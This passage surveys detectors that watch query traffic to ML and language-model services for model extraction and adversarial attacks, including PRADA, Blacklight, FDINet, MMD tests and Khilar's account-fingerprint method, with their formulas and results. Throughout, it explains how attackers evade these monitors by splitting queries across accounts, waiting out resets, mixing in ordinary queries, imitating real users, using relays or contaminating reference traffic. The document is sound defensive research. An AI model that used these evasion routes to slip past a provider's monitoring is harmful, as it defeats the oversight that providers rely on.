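Flagging queries that closely resemble earlier ones works better against query-based adversarial attacks, whose successive queries are nearly identical, than against model extraction, where an attacker learns more from varied queries. Extraction detectors therefore tend to analyse a customer's queries as a set, measuring how they are spaced, how much of the model they cover, or how far they lie from the model's training data.

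### Extraction: the spacing of one client's queries

*PRADA* (2018) tests whether the distances between one client's queries follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Distances between random points in a bounded space are nearly normally distributed, and *PRADA* assumes the same is true of ordinary customers' queries. Several extraction attacks start with a few real images and generate artificial ones by altering them in steps of a fixed size, which produces spikes in the distribution at a few distances.

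For each new query, the detector finds the closest earlier query from the same client that the model put in the same class, and adds the distance to a list. To save time and memory it compares only with a selection of earlier queries, leaving out those that nearly duplicate one already selected. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, the detector drops any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

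*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ *x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, *x̄* is their mean and *a*ᵢ are constants worked out from a normal distribution. *W* is close to 1 for normally distributed values, and the detector raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

On a model that recognised handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 gave no false alarms. It detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. The first 100 queries in each were real images and the rest were artificial. It detected a third attack, which sent random images for its first 5,000 queries, after 5,560 queries.

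An attack stopped after 130 queries can still produce a copy of the model. The stronger of the first two attacks needed only its 100 real images to build a copy that scored 83% for agreement with the original. Another 102,300 queries would have raised the score to 98%.

The right threshold also depends on the model. For a traffic-sign classifier, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one attack. At 0.94, the detector caught that attack after 440 queries, but it raised many false alarms on photographs taken from a car approaching a sign. Such pictures of one sign are very similar to each other and very different from pictures of the next. On other harmless traffic, the false-alarm rate was 0.1%, measured over blocks of 50 queries.

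If an attacker sends only real photographs, as in the attack that Atli and colleagues reproduced, the queries have no artificial spacing to detect. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) queried two image classifiers with pictures from other collections and found that the *W* scores were only slightly lower than those of harmless users. Their detector keeps a sliding window of each account's latest queries, groups them by predicted class, and compares the mean and covariance of their features with those of the training data. It assumes that honest customers' queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do, which is reasonable for a traffic-sign classifier but much less so for a general-purpose language model.

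### How much several users have learned together

A test that examines one client's queries is less effective when an attacker spreads them across several accounts. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) instead estimated how much of a model a group of users could rebuild by pooling the answers they received. They worked with decision trees, which put each input through a series of simple questions until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that assigns it a class.

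If the inputs are numbers, each leaf covers a box-shaped region of possible inputs. For every user and leaf, the monitor stores only the smallest and largest value of each input feature that the user has tried. Suppose a leaf covers incomes from $20,000 to $60,000 and ages from 30 to 50. A user whose queries there ranged from $30,000 to $50,000 and from 35 to 45 has covered half of each range, and so a quarter of the leaf. The monitor adds up these volumes:

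extraction estimate = Σ *p*ᵢ × (volume the user has covered in class *i*) / (total volume of class *i*),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the training data that belongs to class *i*. For features that are categories rather than numbers, Kesarwani and colleagues used a different method. The monitor trains its own tree on the user's queries and answers, and measures how well that tree separates the classes compared with the original.

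To find possible colluders, the monitor looks for the *k* users who together know the most. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of users grows, so the monitor starts with the user who knows the most and repeatedly adds whoever most increases the group's estimated knowledge. This method may miss the group that knows the most, but it needs far fewer checks. Picking five users out of ten takes 40 checks instead of 252, and picking 50 out of 100,000 takes about 5 million instead of a number with more than 180 digits.

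In one test, ten simulated users attacked the same tree at once. After each user had sent 1,000 queries, the estimate was 28% for one user, 51% for three combined and 69% for five combined. A provider with a warning threshold of 50% would have flagged three users together but no single user.

All ten users were attackers, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. That matters because any group of busy, honest customers will also cover much of a model between them. The estimate measures what users would know if they shared their answers, not whether they do share them. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version of this monitor, tried on neural networks, gave high extraction estimates for harmless clients as well. The monitor is probably most useful for judging how much an operator has obtained through accounts that the provider has already linked by other means.

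### FDINet's test for pairs of accounts

Yao and colleagues' own detector, FDINet, measures how far queries lie from the training data and uses the same measurements to group related attackers. For each class, the provider selects training images that the model classifies with high confidence (100 in one test, 20 in the others). The detector measures each query's distance from the selected images of its predicted class at five layers of the model, which gives a list of 500 or 100 numbers. A small neural network classifies each list as harmless or suspicious, and the detector averages the results over a batch of 50 or 500 queries.

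Yao and colleagues compared FDINet with PRADA and SEAT, a 2021 detector that uses a trained encoder to find similar queries. According to Hooda and colleagues, SEAT can force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. The table gives the share of 500-query batches that each detector flagged, as a range across four image classifiers.

| Content of the batch | PRADA | SEAT | FDINet |
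|---|---|---|---|
| Real images altered in small steps | 97–100% | 69–91% | 87–96% |
| Photographs from another collection | 0–39% | 0–65% | 80–100% |
| Images made by a generator | 1–34% | 75–90% | 100% |
| Harmless queries | up to 36% | up to 4% | 0% |

PRADA detected the attacks it was designed for. But on one of the classifiers it flagged 28% and 39% of the batches in two attacks that used outside photographs, and 36% of harmless batches, which is no better than guessing. FDINet also worked with batches of 50, and flagged 80–100% of attack batches and at most 4.1% of harmless ones. The comparison probably favours FDINet, because its neural network must be trained on examples of suspicious images, and in three of the four tests these came from the same collections as the attackers' photographs, although the individual images were different.

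To test two accounts for collusion, FDINet compares the averages of their distance measurements with a two-sample *t*-test,

*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / (*s* √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of measurements. The test produces a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both accounts drew their queries from the same source. Yao and colleagues treat any pair with a *p*-value above 0.05 as colluding.

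Here, a failure to find a difference counts as evidence of collusion, which reverses the test's usual logic. Two unrelated customers who have sent 20 queries each may look like colluders because 20 queries are too few to tell them apart. Yao and colleagues reduce this problem by first removing clients whose queries look harmless. Even among attackers, the test had trouble separating two extraction methods that drew on the same photographs, so it could treat separate operators as one if they had downloaded the same public collection.

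In a simulation with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them colluding, FDINet classified over 91% of pairs correctly for every type of attack. This figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear which pairs it covers. If it covers all 100 clients, there were 4,950 pairs, of which at most 190 were colluding, so a test that never reported collusion would have classified at least 96% correctly. The published formula may instead cover only the colluding clients, and then the figure leaves out false alarms.

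Each simulated account also sent 50,000 queries, which would take an account in Moonshot's relay more than 20 years at six requests a day.

### Adversarial attacks: a separate store for each account

To detect adversarial attacks, Chen and colleagues keep a separate store of queries for each account. A small neural network, called an encoder, turns each image into 256 numbers. They trained it on pairs of images to give similar numbers to an image and its slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, but not to two different images. Comparing pixels directly would be less reliable, because a slight shift changes many pixels. It would also require the provider to keep copies of its customers' images.

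When a query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's store and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the provider closes the account. Chen and colleagues chose 50 because averaging over more similar queries allowed a looser threshold at the same false-alarm rate, but the benefit levelled off at about that number. However, an account can send 50 queries before the detector can react.

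The two attacks tested set off an average of 288 and 6,377 alarms while producing a single adversarial image. They made 14,720 and 325,200 queries respectively, so an alarm came about every 51 queries, which is almost as early as possible. At one account per alarm, the faster attack would use up 288 accounts, but a more recent attack that needed only 1,000 queries would use up about 20.

Storage is cheap. A customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would need 5.5 gigabytes of it, which Chen and colleagues priced at $0.14 a month.

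### Blacklight: one store for all accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues' *Blacklight* (2020) puts all customers' queries into a single store. It compares short fingerprints of the images because comparing the images themselves would take far too long. Checking one image against a million others took 23 minutes on their server.

To make a fingerprint, Blacklight rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide, so that most tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window of 20 values along the image, one value at a time, and hashes the contents of each window together with a secret string. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels produces 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps the first 50 in numerical order. It flags a query if the new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one.

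A small change to the image leaves most of the fingerprint intact. One altered value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows and on average replaces fewer than one of the 50 hashes. An attacker who doesn't know the secret string can't predict which windows the 50 hashes will come from.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks against four image classifiers, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It detected four of the attacks after an average of two to seven queries, and the fifth, which progresses more slowly, after 19 to 48. The false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. Blacklight flagged at least 95% of the queries in the first four attacks and 62–95% in the fifth. When it rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

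Li and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' detector, assuming an attacker who switched accounts after each alarm. It flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and 78–100% of the attacks succeeded. The detector could flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%, because it started again with an empty store after every alarm. Chen and colleagues had expected it only to force such an attacker to use hundreds of accounts for each adversarial image, not to stop the attack.

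Suppose an attacker divides a 14,720-query attack among 300 accounts, so that each sends about 49 queries. If the provider keeps a separate store for each account, no account ever has the 50 earlier queries needed for a comparison, and the provider gets no alarm. With a shared store, the second account's first query can match one from the first account. Splitting the attack still helps the attacker stay under rate limits, but it hides the similarity of the queries only if the accounts are with different companies that each have their own store.

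A shared store also creates a new kind of false alarm, because two customers who innocently upload the same news photograph will match. Li and colleagues measured their detector's false-alarm rate on standard image collections, where such coincidences are probably rarer than among uploads to a popular service. The risk of false alarms is one reason to reject queries instead of closing accounts, since a customer flagged by mistake then loses only one answer.

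Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes of storage per million queries, four times as much as storing the encoder's 256 numbers for each query. A service that receives 70 million image queries a day would fill 140 gigabytes daily. But Blacklight looks up each hash in a table, which takes a few milliseconds however many queries are stored, while the encoder-based detector's search time grows in proportion to the number stored.

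### How resets limit the protection

Providers cannot keep every fingerprint forever, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing the stored fingerprints periodically, for example once a day, and changing the secret string at the same time. Immediately after a reset, Blacklight has no earlier queries to compare new ones with, so a patient attacker can make a little progress in each cycle.

In their simulations, such an attacker got through about one query per cycle. The fastest of the five attacks needed 1,092 cycles, or three years with daily resets, and the slowest would have taken 180 years. Using more accounts would not speed up the attack, because all accounts share the same store. The time depends on how often the provider clears the store. With hourly resets the fastest attack would take about 45 days, and with weekly resets 21 years. A future method that needed only 100 queries would take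 little more than three months with daily resets.

Chen and colleagues considered two ways to limit the store of past queries kept for each account. If the store keeps each query for 100 hours, their most effective attack, which triggers 97 alarms, could avoid them only by waiting 100 hours for each, or more than a year in total. If the store keeps the latest 10,000 queries instead, an attacker can push out old queries by sending new ones. This would take about 970,000 queries and cost roughly $1,500 at the prices of the time, compared with $20 without the defence. A provider that counts queries would also notice the attack much more easily.

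### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A looser threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. Li and colleagues tried having Blacklight flag a query when it shared 15 hashes with an earlier one, instead of 25. For one attack that could alter the image three times as much as usual, this raised the detection rate from 75% to 100%. It also raised the share of harmless queries rejected from 0.0% to 0.74%.

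Hooda and colleagues derived a general limit for an attacker who adds a random change *δ* to an image. Let *M* be the average distance between two harmless queries and *α* the false-alarm rate. Let *K*_U and *K*_L be the largest and smallest factors by which the feature extractor can stretch a distance. The limit is then equivalent to

detection rate ≤ Pr[ ‖*δ*‖ ≤ (*K*_U / *K*_L) × *M* / (1 − *α*) ].

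If only a share *α* of harmless pairs may fall within the threshold *τ*, Markov's inequality implies that *τ* can be at most *K*_U *M* / (1 − *α*). An altered image can set off an alarm only if the change is no larger than *τ* / *K*_L. Combining these two bounds gives the limit. The detection rate can therefore be lower when the attacker's queries are further apart, when harmless queries are closer together, or when the provider allows fewer false alarms.

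In practice, though, the formula sets only a weak limit. Reducing *α* from 1% to 0.1% shrinks the right-hand side of the inequality inside the brackets by less than 1%. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of harmless images. For queries that close together, the formula allows a detection rate of almost 100% at any false-alarm rate.

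Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints used by Blacklight and another detector on two large image collections. Any threshold that caught more attack queries also flagged more harmless ones, and the trade-off became worse when the attack queries were further apart. Spreading the queries out also gives the attacker a less accurate estimate of which direction to move in, so each step achieves less.

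### Using the order of the answers

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks have weakened similarity-based detectors, including Blacklight. A looser threshold would make these detectors harder to evade, but would also flag more of the harmless customers who send similar pictures, such as a shop uploading frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues therefore apply a loose similarity test first, then test the model's answers.

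The second test uses soft labels, the probabilities the model gives to each class. A provider has these even if its API returns only the top label. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, and the probability of the original class tends to drift as the attacker gets closer to a misclassification. Lee and colleagues expected no such trend in harmless pictures that look alike.

Their system groups similar queries and waits until a group has at least 15. It then follows the probability of the class that the model predicted for the first query, and applies the Ljung–Box test, which calculates

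*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) Σ *r*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*),

where *n* is the number of queries and *r*ₖ is the correlation between probabilities *k* queries apart, for several values of *k*. A large *Q* means that the order of the answers matters. With the threshold that Lee and colleagues chose, the test caught every attack sequence of 15 queries and flagged 2% of harmless sequences.

They then compared the full system with Blacklight on sequences of 50 queries. The table shows how many of the 100 sequences of each kind each detector flagged, first for small images and then for larger ones.

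| Sequence | Blacklight, standard settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Blacklight's false-alarm rate was below 0.1% in its original tests, but here it flagged about two thirds of the harmless sequences. Most of the difference arose because two thirds of these sequences consisted of deliberately similar pictures. Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms, but it then missed about half the attacks. The new system avoided both problems, but it was tested on only 300 harmless sequences for each image size, so a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1% could easily have gone unnoticed.

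The second test slows detection. When Lee and colleagues hid 50 attack queries among 7,000 harmless images, their system identified the attack after an average of 20 queries for small images and 45 for larger ones, whereas Blacklight needed two to seven for most attacks in its own tests. On the larger images, 6% of the queries that the new system flagged were harmless, compared with 42% for Blacklight. The new system used at most about 25 megabytes of memory in tests with roughly 30,000 queries each.

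The method depends on harmless sequences having no trend, which may not always be true. As a car approaches a road sign, the sign fills more of each picture, and the probability of the correct class would probably rise steadily. *PRADA* raised many false alarms on this kind of sequence, and Lee and colleagues did not include such sequences in their tests.

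## Testing the traffic of many accounts together

A monitor needs many queries to detect extraction from their content, and one account may never send enough. At six requests a day, an account in Moonshot's relay would take 250 days to send 1,500 queries, while the whole relay sent that many in a little over an hour. A provider can therefore learn more by testing the queries of many accounts together, even before it knows which accounts are linked.

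### Comparing a window with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues test whether the queries in a traffic window have the same mix of meanings as past normal traffic. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for comparing two samples. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) had applied MMD to each user's queries separately, but in the newer test a window can contain the queries of one account, a group of accounts or all customers.

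An encoder first gives queries with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. A function *k* then measures how similar two queries are, from almost 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. For *m* queries *x* in the window and *n* queries *y* from normal traffic,

MMD² = Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) / (*m*(*m* − 1)) + Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / (*n*(*n* − 1)) − 2 Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / (*mn*),

where the first two sums leave out each query's comparison with itself. This is the average similarity within the window, plus the average within normal traffic, minus twice the average between the two. If both samples have the same mix, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.50 within the window, 0.40 within normal traffic and 0.38 between them, MMD² is 0.14.

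The provider can set the threshold without examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of normal samples and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. To test a window, they compared it with 20 normal samples and averaged the scores.

The experiment used 14 pairs of attack and normal query sets, drawn from four published extraction methods. One pair compared an extraction method's medical questions with medical questions from real chatbot users, and another compared text based on Wikipedia with film reviews. Each window held 1,500 queries. The test flagged 0.3% of normal windows. It detected 59.0% of windows when 5% of the queries came from an attack, 93.7% when 10% did, and all of them when 25% or more did.

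The false-alarm rate was 0.3%, not the roughly 5% expected from a threshold at the 95th percentile, because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison per window, the rate rose to 5.3%. A service with 70 million queries a day would fill about 47,000 windows, so even a 0.3% rate would produce about 140 false alarms a day.

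Detectors designed for images did much worse on text. In its original form, PRADA flagged 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than guessing. SEAT flagged 14.3% of normal users and 15.0% of attackers.

### Why a small share is hard to detect

If a share *ρ* of the window comes from an attack and the rest has exactly the normal mix, the expected MMD² is *ρ*² times its value for a window of pure attack queries. It falls to 1% of that value at a share of 10%, and to 0.25% at a share of 5%. Random variation in the score shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries, so detection depends on *ρ*²*n*. If the attack's share halves, the provider needs a window four times as large to detect it equally well. Detecting a 1% share as well as a 5% share of 1,500 queries would take 37,500 queries.

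Measurements by Liu and colleagues on five of the pairs fit this pattern. With the attack's share fixed at 5%, they detected 1.2% of attacks with windows of 100 queries and 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

Detection also depends on how much the attack queries differ from the normal ones, which the averages don't show. At a share of 5%, the detection rate ranged from 4% to 100% across the 14 pairs. At 10%, it was at least 99% for 12 pairs but 61% and 51% for the other two. In both of those pairs, the attacker's questions came from Wikipedia text and the normal customers asked reading-comprehension questions.

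### A fingerprint for each account

The MMD test can show that a window is unusual, but not which accounts caused this. The detector in *The Limits of Query Monitoring* looks for a group of accounts whose queries depart from normal traffic in the same way. Khilar tested it with the simulated 50-account campaigns described earlier, treating each internet address in the public ChatGPT logs as an account.

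The detector first gives each account a fingerprint. An encoder places each query as a point in a space of meanings. The detector lays several hundred random waves across that space and, for each wave, adds up its values at the account's queries:

*ρ*ₐ(*ω*) = Σ exp(−*i* *ω* · *φ*(*x*)),

where *φ*(*x*) is the position of query *x* and *ω* sets the direction and length of the wave. If the account asks about many subjects, high and low values mostly cancel out. If it keeps returning to one subject, they add up.

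Some subjects are popular with everyone, so the detector then subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of average queries would produce, and scales the difference by how much normal accounts vary. It calculates both adjustments from the previous four weeks of traffic. The result, *y*ₐ, describes how account *a* differs from recent normal use.

The detector then builds a matrix with a row and a column for every account. Each entry is the product of two accounts' adjusted fingerprints, which is large if both differ from normal traffic in the same way. The matrix's leading eigenvector weights each account by how much it contributes to the strongest shared pattern. The suspected group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight.

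A single account can easily dominate the result of this first version. Suppose a student asks only about chemistry, and the student's adjusted fingerprint has a length of 10. Fifty colluding accounts have fingerprints of length 1, all pointing towards mathematics. The matrix entry that compares the student's account with itself is 10² = 100, while the whole campaign contributes 50 × 1² = 50. The leading eigenvector therefore points to the student. If half of each colluding account's queries were ordinary, the fingerprints would be about half as long, and the campaign's contribution would fall to about 12.5.

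Khilar's improved version, called hollowing, removes each account's comparison with itself and ignores length:

*R*ₐᵦ = *y*ₐ · *y*ᵦ / (‖*y*ₐ‖ ‖*y*ᵦ‖) for different accounts, and 0 for an account with itself.

Before this step, the detector also subtracts the accounts' average fingerprint to remove any change that affects everyone that week. In the example, the student now contributes nothing and the campaign contributes 49, whether or not the accounts also send ordinary queries. Real fingerprints are noisier than this, so mixing in ordinary queries still makes a campaign harder to detect.

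Finally, the detector scores the suspected group by how strongly its queries concentrate on a broad subject, compared with how many are near-duplicates. It scores past windows the same way, comparing each with the weeks before that window, and raises an alarm if the group's score is higher than about 99% of those past scores.

The past windows have to be real, because creating artificial normal weeks by shuffling accounts or queries would remove the similarities between ordinary users that the detector has to tolerate. Khilar set a threshold only once, on early weeks, to flag 1% of harmless weeks, but it flagged 12% of later harmless weeks.

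### Seventeen unseen weeks

Khilar designed the detectors using one set of weeks, then fixed every setting and ran them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm. The last version examines up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

| Traffic added to the week | First version | With hollowing | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
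| Campaign with questions from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same campaign, with half its queries ordinary | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign that closely matches real users' queries | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless maths benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless maths benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three versions detected the plain campaign in most weeks, but their false-alarm rate was about twice the intended 1%. Only hollowing still worked when half the queries were ordinary. Its detection rate was then 50–57% over three repeats, 89% with a different encoder, and 96% when Khilar tested each week's entire population.

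Seventeen weeks are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% precisely. Each version raised false alarms in only two or three of those weeks. Khilar took many samples from each week, but samples from the same week share events and users. In the earlier weeks, hollowing raised no false alarms in 960 samples, which would put the true rate below about 0.3% if the samples were independent. Because they came from only 24 weeks, Khilar concludes that the true rate could be as high as 12%.

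An alarm also identifies only part of a campaign. In the earlier weeks, the first version flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts, although 94–100% of the accounts it flagged did belong to the campaign.

### Why the two studies' false-alarm rates differ

Khilar also ran a version of Liu and colleagues' test on the earlier weeks. Its threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it flagged 11.6% of harmless windows, compared with 0.3% in the original study. It detected 60% of the plain maths campaigns, although the colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts. In the original study, the test detected every attack that supplied 25% of the queries and 93.7% of those that supplied 10%.

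The main reason is probably that normal traffic changes over time. Liu and colleagues split each collection of normal queries at random, set the threshold on one part and measured false alarms on the other, so the mix of queries in the two parts differed only by chance. Khilar set the threshold on past weeks and tested it on later ones, when users were asking about different things. MMD measures any difference between two samples, so it responds to a new school term or a popular news story as well as to an attack. A larger window reduces random variation but not this kind of change, so beyond a certain size, enlarging it no longer helps detect small attacks.

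The two results therefore apply to different situations. Liu and colleagues show how sensitive the test is when the provider knows what normal traffic looks like. A provider may roughly know this for an API with one narrow task, such as sorting film reviews. Traffic to a general chatbot is closer to Khilar's data. Khilar's own detector held its false-alarm rate better because its score compares two measurements of the same group, and many weekly changes affect both.

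Both studies added simulated attacks to harmless text. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, found no public labelled dataset of adversarial language-model use, so had to simulate campaigns too. Khilar's data come from a consumer chatbot, where an address doesn't always correspond to one person. Business customers probably send more repetitive queries, which could make each test easier or harder to use.

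### Benign coordination

Ordinary users often send similar queries at the same time, for example when students face the same deadline or a company's staff share a script. Khilar argues that this benign coordination sets the limit on what any monitor can detect from queries alone. A detector that looks for the most unusual group of accounts will find one every week, even when there is no attack. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the provider has to set the threshold above the score of the most unusual harmless group in the other 99%, and a campaign that scores below the threshold escapes detection.

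A single group of harmless accounts can hide an attack campaign. In a simulation with an image classifier, Khilar added groups of ten harmless accounts that sent half their queries about one narrow subject. These groups scored 83–159 on a measure of concentration, while the attacks scored 26–30. With 100 accounts, adding one such group per window cut the detection rate from 100% to zero.

Benign coordination also changes over time. Khilar measured it by dividing the leading eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix by its value after shuffling queries among accounts. This ratio would be 1 if users were independent. On the same chatbot, it rose from 1.14 in the earlier weeks to 2.22 in the 17 later weeks. A provider can calculate the ratio from its own logs without knowing of any attack, and should do so before relying on published detection rates.

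The harmless benchmark runs in the table are an extreme case of benign coordination. A customer who uses several accounts to test a model on a standard set of maths problems sends almost the same queries as someone copying its mathematical ability. The detector caught campaigns of human-written maths questions more often (94%) than machine-written ones (79%), although Khilar had expected it to recognise deduplicated machine-written datasets. It detects groups of accounts that concentrate on a subject few other users ask about, whatever their purpose.

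The method is therefore also weak against campaigns that cover many subjects. In the earlier weeks, the first version caught 93% of campaigns using the maths dataset, 62% of those using programming tasks and 1% of those using general instructions. A harmless benchmark covering many school and university subjects set off an alarm in only 2–7% of weeks, compared with about 80% for the maths benchmark.

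### When a campaign looks exactly like real users

Khilar proves that no test can reliably detect a campaign whose queries follow the same pattern as those of a real group of users. Suppose such a harmless group appears in a share *π* of weeks, independently of other traffic, and the provider allows false alarms in a share *α* of weeks. Then

detection rate ≤ *α* / *π*.

A week with the campaign looks exactly like a week with the harmless group, so a test that caught the campaign half the time would also raise an alarm in half of the weeks with the group. If the group appears in one week in five, those alarms alone give a false-alarm rate of 10%. To keep false alarms at 1%, the provider has to accept a detection rate of at most 5%. A better encoder or a larger computer would not change this, but a new kind of evidence, such as payment details, might.

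By Wald's approximation, a campaign that imperfectly imitates real users takes longer to detect the closer the imitation is. But imitating real users also limits what an attacker can ask. In the chatbot logs, 1.48% of queries were about the kind of mathematics the simulated attackers wanted. If 50 accounts together sent 1,640 queries a week for 12 weeks, ordinary use would include about 290 such queries. Khilar calculates that the attacker could add only about 51 more before an ideal monitor, given a list of the accounts to watch, would be expected to detect the campaign. A real monitor has no such list, so the attacker could add more.

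Relays, such as the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, avoid this limit because they forward genuine questions instead of imitating users. If a relay's accounts carry the same mix of questions as ordinary accounts, the limit of *α*/*π* applies and a defender can't detect the relay from its queries alone.

However, a relay's accounts may differ somewhat from ordinary ones. A real user tends to return to the same few subjects, while one relay account may send questions from many unrelated people. A relay might also forward only the more valuable questions. Khilar did not simulate relays, so nobody has yet measured how much such differences help detection. A provider that has already identified relay accounts by other means could look for these differences in its own records.

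### What a covert campaign gives up

Hiding queries from a monitor may make them less useful for training the attacker's copy. To measure this, Khilar trained a small language model on each campaign's questions and answers, then tested it on school maths problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before training. The table shows the improvement from 3,000 queries and how often the detector with hollowing caught each campaign. The detection rate for written questions comes from the earlier weeks, and the other rates come from the 17 later weeks.

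| Campaign | Improvement in percentage points | Weeks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a maths dataset | 10.4 | 100% |
| The same, with half the queries ordinary | 7.6 | 57% |
| Questions written to resemble real users' | 4.4 | about 0% |
| Close match to real users' queries | 2.2 | 4% |

The campaigns that evaded every detector kept at most 42% of the improvement (4.4 of 10.4 points). When half of a campaign's queries were ordinary, those queries did not improve the model, so the campaign improved it about as much as a campaign half its size with no ordinary queries.

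The 42% figure comes from a very small experiment. Khilar used one student model, two training runs and 400 test problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The answers came from existing datasets and logs instead of a live model. The model that wrote the user-like questions was also weak, and only 7.9% of its attempts passed as real users' questions. A stronger model would probably do better, and a relay wouldn't have to write questions at all, so hiding may hold an attacker back much less than it did in this experiment.

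The disadvantage also disappeared when the student model already had some mathematical ability. One such model improved by 9.8 points after 100 queries and gained nothing more from 900, because it mainly had to learn the format of the answers. An attacker with 50 accounts could send those 100 queries using each account only twice. The campaigns reported in 2026 involved millions of exchanges, which suggests that their operators wanted their models to learn more than the format.

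Liu and colleagues also tested attack queries chosen to look more like normal traffic. This lowered detection at a share of 5% from 84% to 70%, but also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. At a share of 10% or more, the test still detected every attack.

An attacker keeps the answers already collected after being detected, so a weekly test is slow for attacks like the plain maths campaign. Khilar's detectors usually caught that campaign in its first week, but that week's 1,640 queries were enough for an improvement of 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 points available from 10,000 queries. A stricter rule, which kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, took three weeks to catch the campaign, by which time the attacker had gained 12.7 points.

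### Small campaigns among many accounts

Khilar's main tests used 50 colluding accounts, which made up 14–50% of all accounts. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 would be 0.05%. Khilar also tested larger populations and found no detector that worked with a usable false-alarm rate when colluding accounts were 2.5% or less of the total. Even 3,500 accounts, roughly the number Alibaba used at its peak, would fall below 2.5% on any service with more than 140,000 active accounts.

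Khilar created these larger populations by combining accounts from different weeks, and kept the campaign at 50 accounts. As the campaign's share of the population fell from 20% to 0.5%, the first version's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. But when Khilar gave the scoring step the true list of colluding accounts, their score was above the threshold at every population size. The detector failed to select the right accounts because harmless groups formed stronger patterns in the matrix.

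Examining up to 20 groups largely solved the selection problem. This version found 93–100% of plain campaigns among as many as 10,000 accounts, but only with a threshold that Khilar chose after seeing the scores for harmless traffic. A real provider has to choose the threshold in advance. In tests on about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, the best threshold chosen in advance gave false alarms in 5% of windows. It caught 53–100% of plain campaigns but only 3–10% of those in which half the queries were ordinary. Real results could be worse, because the test populations were combined from many weeks and contain less benign coordination than a single busy week.

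Testing the accounts in small, separate groups does not help. Khilar split a population so that each group contained only one colluding account, and every detector failed in all 352 tests. A campaign can be detected only by comparing its accounts with each other, so a provider that divides its monitoring by region or product may separate the accounts it needs to compare.

### Protecting the record of normal traffic

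Both methods learn what is normal from past traffic and work badly if that traffic already contains the attack. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding attack queries to their reference collection and setting the threshold again.

| Attack queries in the reference | False alarms | Detection at a 5% share | Detection at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
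| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If the reference contains attack queries, a window with the same share of them looks normal and a clean window looks unusual. Heavy contamination should therefore be easy to notice, because the provider gets many alarms on traffic it has good reason to trust. Contamination of 1% is more dangerous in this respect because it halves detection of the smallest attacks without changing the false-alarm rate.

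Khilar's detectors had a similar weakness. When a campaign had grown gradually through the calibration period, detection in the 17 later weeks fell from 98% to 32% with hollowing, from 80% to 2% with the first version, and from 89% to zero with the version that examines several groups. Khilar considers this the most serious threat to all the detectors.

Keeping a longer history hardly helps, because the threshold is the score that only 1% of past windows exceed. Attack windows can therefore determine the threshold once they make up more than 1% of the history. If attack traffic badly contaminated eight weeks, the provider would need more than 800 weeks of records, or about 15 years, to keep those weeks below 1%.

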